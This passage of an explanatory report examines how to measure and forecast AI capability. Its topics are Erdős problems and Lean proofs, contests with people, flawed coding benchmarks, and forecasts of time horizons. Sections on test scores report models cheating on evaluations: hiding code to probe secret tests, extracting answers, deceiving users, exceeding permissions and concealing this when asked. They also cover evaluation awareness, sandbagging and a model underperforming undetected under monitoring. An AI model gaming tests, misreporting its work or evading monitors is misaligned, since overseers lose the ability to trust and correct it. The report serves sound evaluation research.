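| Superhuman in a field | Better work than leading specialists on a fair sample of what the field does, including choosing problems and judging ideas |
| Superintelligent | Work well beyond the best people's in most fields, including those where a good answer takes years to recognise |

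Chess programs have outperformed people at a single task for decades. Success at some of a field's tasks does not show success in the whole field. For example, a system that proves theorems better than anyone may still be poor at deciding which theorems are worth proving.

### Problems nobody has solved

One way to test a system beyond the human level is to give it problems that people have failed to solve. But some problems remain open only because few people have tried them, and others only appear to be open. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when it had found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution.

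Bloom later helped Epoch AI create a more demanding test, which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. From 652 open problems, he chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. Each had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives a model one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. To succeed, it must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. A separate program checks that the submission proves exactly the statement Epoch AI set.

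GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's lead seems unlikely to be luck, because it solved the same two problems in all ten attempts that Epoch AI made with it, at no more than $271 per solution. With larger budgets and other agent set-ups, it solved three more, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. All these attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on the remaining problems, produced no solution.

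By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra's 3% score therefore reflects what it could do on a small budget, and other systems could already do more. Models trained after those solutions appeared can be compared fairly only on the remaining 51 problems.

Requiring a Lean proof also lowers scores. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May, its written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the proof relied on. A model could make a similar discovery and still score zero if it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

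Another bias favours AI. The list contains only problems that people had failed to solve, so the human score started at zero by design. Suppose a person and an AI system are equally good and each solve half of 100 problems, with no correlation between which ones they solve. The AI would solve about 25 of the 50 problems that the person failed, so on those 50 it would score 50% and the person 0%. Scoring both on the problems that the AI failed would reverse the result. Solving an open problem shows superhuman performance on that problem, but it is weaker evidence that the system is the better mathematician.

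### Proofs that a computer can check

OpenAI's release on 6 October 2026 contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI did not publish the problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can assess the model's best work but can't reliably calculate its success rate.

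About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 families chosen for the fame of their problems and recorded Lean proofs of the main result for 19, two of them only partly inspected. These are some of the claims:

| Claim | Lean proof of the main result |
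|---|---|
| The Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions to computing problems, is true | Yes |
| Hadwiger's conjecture, about colouring networks, is false | Yes |
| Colouring the plane so that points one unit apart always differ takes at least six colours | Yes |
| The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8 | Partly inspected |
| No algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a rational solution | No; relies on other OpenAI manuscripts |
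| In four dimensions, a set containing a unit line segment in every direction has full dimension | No |

Xie read the Lean files but did not run them, so a "yes" in the survey means that a formal proof was present, not that Xie had confirmed it.

Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the unverified manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says the company found the problem in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

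Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, and his colleagues built an AI tool for checking proofs. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), he reports that the tool found mistakes the company's own model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Outside mathematicians have supported part of one result, on Crouzeix's conjecture about functions of matrices. Several other 2026 preprints present proofs of the basic version of the conjecture, but OpenAI's manuscript claims a stronger one. Most of the results without Lean proofs have been neither confirmed nor refuted.

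Some of these systems' results are hard to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician says that a paper on one of his favourite problems was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI later claimed to have proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. The company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered whether it was correct.

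Lean makes it possible to check a proof that nobody can follow. Liu reports that Levent Alpöge announced in November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and released a Lean proof of reportedly 17 million lines, which is too long for a person to referee by reading. A computer can check the steps, while people check whether the much shorter statement at the end is the Riemann hypothesis.

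Even short statements can be hard to translate correctly. Formal Conjectures, the library that supplied 50 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, contained 3,604 statements in October and had accepted 511 corrections to faulty translations. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* reports that AI audits found translation mistakes for 11 of the 50 papers after people had already reviewed the translations. A model can earn credit for proving a faulty statement that is much easier than the intended one.

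A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow. The paper's version of one lemma requires *m* + 4 derivatives of the input to control *m* derivatives of a solution. The closest Lean result requires *m* + 5, which makes it weaker, and uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean check doesn't show the paper to be right, though they do not claim that it is wrong. This matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the paper, but less for measuring capability, because the system has produced a valid proof of the theorem either way.

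Even if most of the October results hold up, they won't show that the model is superhuman in mathematics as a whole. Xie found many apparently new lemmas and constructions in the 38 families, but no new foundational theory comparable to the most important ones people have developed. The manuscripts also don't show whether the model can choose good problems, because OpenAI has not explained where all the problems came from.

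### Contests with people

A contest can show which side is better without an expert to mark the answers. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint by researchers from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

The donations are especially good evidence because they measure what people did, without anyone having to judge which appeal was better. They show an advantage over the professionals tested at that task. Holding a political coalition together for years takes other skills too, and a persuasive argument can be false.

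Entrants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probabilities of future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Nobody has the answers in advance, so a model can't have memorised them. An AI has now won one of these tournaments, but a single win is weak evidence. If 20 of 200 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, an AI would win one tournament in ten by luck. Repeated wins by the same system would be much more convincing.

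Contests between AI systems can still rank them after they outperform people. Chess programs play one another, and testers could likewise have two AI systems appeal to similar groups of donors. The results would show which system was better, but not how far either was ahead of people.

### Finding errors without an answer key

Testers can also look for contradictions. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a certain law by 2030, but only a 60% chance that it will do so by 2032. A law passed by 2030 has also been passed by 2032, so the second probability can't be lower than the first. At least one of them must be off by five percentage points or more, and testers can tell this without knowing what the parliament will do.

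The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting error, shows the cost of the contradiction. For each forecast, it squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Changing both forecasts to 65% would reduce the total error in every case:

| What happens | Error with 70% and 60% | Error with 65% and 65% |
|---|---|---|
| The law passes by 2030 | 0.250 | 0.245 |
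| The law passes in 2031 or 2032 | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| The law does not pass by 2032 | 0.850 | 0.845 |

Testers can apply the same idea to questions that experts can't answer, such as what long-term effects two rival policies would have. They can ask each question several times to allow for random variation in the answers.

If a system's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistent answers may all be wrong. A system that gave every law a 50% chance by both dates would pass this check but be useless as a forecaster. A system could also fail the check and still predict better than any person, since people contradict themselves too.

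### What quick checks leave out

Except for consistency checks, these methods need a result that someone can establish with confidence, usually soon. Epoch AI's related collection of unsolved problems, described in *About FrontierMath*, includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify. Forecasting tournaments need events with clear outcomes, and most persuasion experiments need an effect that researchers can measure within the study.

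The outcome of a strategic decision rarely shows whether an AI's advice was better than people's. A government that follows an AI's advice in a trade dispute sees how that plan turned out, but never learns what would have happened under its ministers' plan. One good outcome could be luck, and the government can't repeat the dispute to check. Simulated disputes could be repeated, but the results would depend on how well the simulation's designers understood real ones.

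Tests could show that AI systems are superhuman in mathematics while leaving their strategic judgement largely unmeasured. That judgement may also be much weaker than their mathematics, given the gap METR found in November between software and evaluation design.

### A threshold for superintelligence

A defensible threshold would need a list of fields, fixed in advance, that included strategy and other work that can't be checked quickly. It would also need to specify how many of those fields a system must excel in, and what margin counts as "well beyond the best humans". Measuring that margin requires a scale. Chess ratings provide one, but there is no accepted scale for the quality of political judgement.

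The choice of human comparison group would matter just as much. A system might beat every individual mathematician and still achieve less than the whole profession, whose members specialise and correct one another. Outperforming all human institutions is a far higher standard than outperforming any one person, but people use "superintelligence" for both. Morris and colleagues' Superhuman level requires a system to outperform every person, but does not specify whether it must also outperform people working together.

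Cost further complicates the comparison. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on computing to get five solutions from Astra, and mathematicians with the same money might have solved some of the problems too. If the people in the comparison could also use AI, the human standard would rise with every new model, but banning it would make the contest less like real work.

Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for outperforming people, partly because the right comparison depends on the threshold's purpose. Someone worried about losing control of AI might compare a system with a whole government, while an employer would compare it with the best person it could hire. Even if researchers agreed on a definition, they would lack tests for much of what it covered. Measuring tasks by how long they take people would not solve this, because nobody can time people on work that no person can do.

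## When test scores cannot be taken at face value

A test can give the wrong score even when people can do its tasks and grade the answers. Faulty answer keys and small budgets make a system look less capable than it is, while leaked solutions and cheating make it look more capable. These errors don't reliably cancel out, so a reader needs to know which ones affect a score and in which direction.

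### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports, has both kinds of error. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

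In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so many correct fixes failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the tests for one problem covered three mathematical bugs, although its description covered only one.

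The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for a strong model, and flawed problems tend to be more common in that group. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so this ceiling may explain part of the apparent slowdown.

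Leaks of benchmark problems into training data also inflated some of the same scores. The problems come from public code projects, which many developers use to train their models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 percentage points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that setting. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. For some problems, all three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description.

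OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review led by AI agents put the share at 27.4%, and human engineers put it at 34.1%. Both reviews covered only the 286 tasks that an automated filter had flagged, so they would have missed any broken tasks the filter missed.

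The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If no model could pass the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI found to be broken, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these tasks have such lax tests that an incomplete fix can pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

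Faulty answer keys also affected FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. By comparison, Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, contain errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the FrontierMath corrections raised scores for all models but left the rankings similar. Leaks are more likely to change the rankings, because a leak helps the models that saw the answers, while a wrong answer key penalises every strong model.

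### One set of runs, three time horizons

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol hid code in its interim submissions to learn about one task's secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

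METR's estimate of Sol's 50% time horizon depends on how it scores these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task will the agent complete by permitted means? |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How well does the agent do in the runs where it follows the rules? |
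| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | How long a task can the agent get a pass on by any means? |

An agent might attempt a long task ten times, with three honest passes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. Without cheating, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on how many of those four attempts would have succeeded.

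METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who needs the work done properly. This method can understate ability, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have solved. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in a set of Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, Claude still answered eight correctly.

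Discarding runs in which agents cheated distorts the result if agents cheat more on hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived users or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. For Sol, discarding these runs left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval stretched to more than five years of full-time work.

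Counting cheating as success helps show whether an agent can get around controls, but it measures software skill poorly, because an exploit found in minutes could earn a pass on a task that takes a person a week. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

Cheating had made much less difference to METR's earlier time-horizon estimates. In November 2025, METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, or about 3 hours 50 minutes if cheating counted as success. GPT-5.4's later estimate was 6 hours, or about 13 hours if cheating counted. The ratio between the two scoring methods therefore rose from 1.4 to about 2 and then to at least 24.

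Much of the last increase probably reflects the shortage of long tasks. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so reclassifying a few runs can change the estimate substantially. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

All these corrections depend on finding the cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cybersecurity tests in which an AI monitor reviewed models' reasoning and actions. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the monitor may miss cases.

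Evaluators have to check for cheating themselves, because the models did not consistently admit to it when asked and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left it out too. A low rate of detected cheating can therefore mean either that a model rarely cheats or that it hides cheating well. METR says it could become more worried about future models if they showed much less visible misbehaviour.

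### Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model can recognise a test and still perform at its full ability, so evidence of awareness alone doesn't show that a score is too low.

Researchers often check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs that it is aware of being tested. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly by telling it that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still scored between 99.6% and 100%. Reviewers found moderate or stronger signs of awareness in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison samples.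 GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to underperform on purpose, or it may have done well because it recognised a test of honesty.

A model's written reasoning does not always reveal its ability to recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that models could distinguish tests from real use when asked. Different measures can also conflict. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors did, but an automated audit suggested the opposite.

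In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and judged situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself, "weakly implausible". It is hard to separate self-knowledge from memorised text in these studies. However, a more generous scoring rule could change the verdict to "weakly plausible", and the evidence covers models only up to mid-2025.

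It is also hard to tell whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research had found that GPT-5 deceived less when it showed such awareness. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo no longer considers this correlation clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it recognised the test.

The evidence for spontaneous sandbagging is weaker. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarises AISI's finding that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there is no evidence yet that they attempt it unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, reports growing evidence that sandbagging already occurs. The two papers may define "spontaneous" differently, since a test can give a model a motive to fail without telling it to. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring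 of Claude Opus 5 in internal use had found no sandbagging.

Such findings are less reassuring when a model is harder to monitor. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that reviewers are less able to detect problems from its reasoning and actions. Sify reports that when researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes underperform without being detected.

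Sandbagging weakens low scores much more than high ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time if it tries, and a model without it passes 1% of the time. The tester's estimate after each result depends on whether an able model might hide the ability:

| Chance that an able model sandbags | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
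|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 9% |
| 20% | 99% | 22% |

When an able model has another way to fail a test, a failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability, but a pass is still strong evidence of the ability because a model without it rarely passes. Undetected cheating and test leaks, by contrast, make a pass less informative.

METR tries to rule out hidden abilities partly by questioning the model's developer. For GPT-5, it introduced an assurance checklist for OpenAI to answer. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading, and that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) was unlikely.

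METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers for the later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. METR did not verify these statements, so their reliability depends on OpenAI's candour and its knowledge of its own model.

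METR also had an AI monitor search the model's reasoning for signs of sandbagging. It flagged seven runs, and human reviewers dismissed them all as false alarms. In an earlier check, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could miss some real ones. METR therefore compared the score with other benchmarks and with what OpenAI expected given the computing power used in training. A model that hid a large part of its ability should fall short of both.

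### Weak set-ups and unreleased models

A small token budget can lower a model's score even without deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's playbook cites an AISI test of cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Scores were still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound. By contrast, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained little from more than 5 million tokens on METR's tasks. METR allowed 32 million, which is good evidence that the budget did not limit the model's score.

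The effect of a harness is harder to predict. Two memory settings greatly affected Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one run with Codex, its own coding product. But when METR tried the Codex harness with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it estimated a horizon of under an hour, much shorter than with METR's own harness. The comparison was imperfect because the task sets differed, but it suggests that testers should try several harnesses instead of assuming that the developer's is best.

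Removing one source of underestimation can introduce an overestimate. AISI has run cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' safety filters, to see what a capable attacker could do. Removing the filters prevents them from hiding a model's ability, but internet access also lets a model search for a published solution.

A low success rate can also conceal a useful ability. If an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts at $50 each, one success costs $2,500 on average. That may be cheap for an attacker who can tell which attempt worked. OpenAI therefore recommends considering the expected cost per success as well as the success rate.

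Public tests also leave out unreleased models, so they can understate what the best existing systems can do. When METR projected OpenAI's progress in 2025, it allowed for OpenAI having similar models internally 60 days before release. If horizons double every four months, 60 days of progress would lengthen them by about 40%. The delay can vary widely, so this isn't a standard correction.

Periodic testing of companies' models reduces this blind spot. For its early-2026 study of rogue agents, METR tested the most capable internal models that four leading companies shared with it, without waiting for a release. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. But participation was voluntary, and a company could withdraw without the public knowing.

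### Do several measures correct one another?

One reply to these problems is that independent measures seldom fail in the same direction. A leak might inflate one score and a faulty answer key might lower another, but if most measures agree, their shared result should be about right. With GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR would have had much less reason to reject the 270-hour figure if it had had only its own task suite.

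Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence of an ability when the benchmarks share a source of error. Suppose each of five benchmarks has a 20% chance of overstating an ability. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five overstate it is about 0.03%. But if there is a 10% chance that something inflates all five scores together, such as training on the projects the tasks come from, the chance is at least 10%. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both take tasks from the history of code projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated tests.

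Several tests can also underestimate a model for the same reason. Small budgets can lower scores on many long tasks, and a model trying to hide a dangerous ability would have reason to fail every test of it. More public benchmarks would not show how well a model performs if nobody outside the company has tested it.

An error shared by several models distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts their individual scores. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, the estimated time horizons of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them barely changed, even though both original estimates had been too low. Trends are similarly reliable if the error stays constant over time, but the treatment of cheating affected Sol's estimate far more than those of earlier models. The most useful cross-checks come from methods with different weaknesses, such as private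 tests, records of real work and repeated contests.

### What a published score should include

Some rules already require testers to address these problems. Apollo Research (2026) explains that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for rigorous tests, methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and safety margins for uncertainty. OpenAI's playbook lists details that evaluators should report, subject to security and confidentiality. The cases above suggest some additions, including the scoring of cheating, known faults in the tasks and the developer's control over publication:

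| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the test estimates the most a system can do, compares systems or checks safeguards |
| System | Model version, reasoning setting, tools, harness and filters; whether the developer has a stronger unreleased model |
| Tasks | What they test, the benchmark version, known faults and whether the items are public |
| Budget | Tokens, time, attempts and cost; whether performance was still improving at the limit |
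| Result | The range of uncertainty and the score under each treatment of cheating |
| Checks | How testers looked for leaks, cheating, refusals, awareness and sandbagging, and how many runs each affected |
| Independence | Which assurances nobody verified, and what the developer could review or remove |

METR's post on Sol meets several of these requirements. It names the task suite, describes the access OpenAI provided and gives all three horizons, but it does not state the cheating rate or the token budget. It also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information.

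## Forecasting capability from past trends

Even a carefully reported score describes only an existing model, so a government that wants a law in place before AI can do most office work also needs to know roughly when that will be. Some forecasters extend a trend in past measurements, and others model how much AI will speed up its own development. Survey organisations and online platforms collect the judgements of AI experts, of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) or of anyone who wants to take part. In 2026, these forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century, although the forecasters did not all define it the same way.

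### Working out a date from a trend

To extend a trend, a forecaster needs a starting value, a growth rate and a target. Suppose the starting value is METR's 16-hour time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview and the target is a working month, or 167 hours. The number of doublings between them is log₂(167/16), or 3.4. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently, agents will reach the target in about 14 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they will need about 24. Counting from March 2026, that means spring 2027 or early 2028. More distant targets give these results:

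| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 14 months | 24 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 28 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.3 | 41 months | 72 months |

If the true starting horizon were 7 hours instead of 16, an error by a factor of 2.3, every forecast date would move later by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate. An error in the doubling time matters more for longer target tasks. Using the wrong one of the two rates moves the date by 10 months for a target of one working month and by 31 months for ten working years. A noisy horizon estimate is therefore tolerable when forecasting month-long tasks, but forecasts about year-long tasks need an accurate growth rate.

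The forecaster's choice of success rate also changes the forecast date. Naam gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a working month. At the faster doubling rate, agents would reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in about 22 months, eight months later than at 50%.

The kind of task can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that agents' horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's suite. Its author had expected a factor of about four. At that 20-fold ratio, an agent with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks could handle easily checked tasks of about 320 hours. The same article estimates that the horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies is a half or a third of METR's figure. That gap is much smaller than the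 33-fold gap Naam found for OpenAI.

### Will growth speed up, hold steady or slow down?

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the AI 2027 scenario, expects horizons to grow faster than exponentially. One reason is that better AI speeds up AI research. The other would apply even if research stayed at the same pace. A discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog sets out a toy model in which a person and an AI both get further with a task the longer they work. The AI starts ahead but gains less per hour, so the person eventually overtakes it. The AI's horizon is the time at which that happens:

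horizon = AI's head start / (person's hourly gain − AI's hourly gain)

Suppose the AI's head start is 10 points and the person gains 5 points an hour. As the AI's hourly gain rises from 4 points to 4.25, 4.5 and 4.75, the horizon lengthens from 10 hours to about 13, 20 and 40. At 5 points, the person never catches up and the horizon is infinite. But the toy model assumes that the AI's hourly gain will reach 5 points. If it levelled off at 4.75, the horizon would stop lengthening at 40 hours.

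The case for steady growth is that the recent rate has lasted through several generations of models. Epoch AI's index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. The Anthropic Institute's *When AI builds itself* projects that, if the trend in task length holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take people weeks. OpenAI's November report also gives this view some support. OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

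Others think the recent rate depends on inputs that can't keep growing so quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. One possible cause is the growing share of training compute used for reinforcement learning. When that share is 1%, a company can increase reinforcement learning tenfold and add only 9% to the total. Once it is half, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Mother Jones adds that the gains of recent years came with huge increases in money and computing power, which may not continue. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI.

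These views can be turned into rough predictions for the end of 2027, again starting from 16 hours in March 2026:

| Growth | Assumption | 50% horizon at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | The first doubling takes four months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last | About 3,100 hours (18 working months) |
| Steady | A doubling every four months | About 720 hours (4 working months) |
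| Slowing | A doubling every four months until the end of 2026, then every seven | About 300 hours (under 2 working months) |

On all three paths, the horizon passes one working month between March and July 2027, so that milestone will be of little help in telling them apart. The paths diverge widely only later. On the first path, doubling times shrink so quickly that the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2029.

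### Modelling the feedback from AI to AI research

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) began by extending METR's trend to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineers at a leading company do, much faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast in December 2025 with a fuller simulation of how automation speeds up research. The changes made the group's median date for fully automated coding three to five years later.

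The new model still used time horizons to estimate how much effective computing power an automated coder would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge two weaknesses of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, and small differences produce very different forecast dates.

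They now prefer to use coding uplift, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. They subtract 1, because an uplift of 1 means no benefit, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially:

months until automation = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that full automation would need an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028.

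The forecast depends heavily on the present uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. An April survey of Anthropic staff gave a geometric mean of 4, which is probably too high. With Kokotajlo's other two estimates unchanged, raising the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

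The three forecasters combined the simulation with their own judgement to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their forecasts assume that companies advance as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
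|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A model of feedback makes its assumptions explicit, but people still have to choose them. The three who worked on the same model agreed on the definition, yet their 90% dates were up to 40 years apart.

### The revision of November 2026

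METR's report on Anthropic changed these forecasts within a week. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from the report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

The update focuses on two more demanding milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously put the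 chance of an SAR before 2029 at 50%, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

They tried several ways of estimating when an SAR would arrive:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
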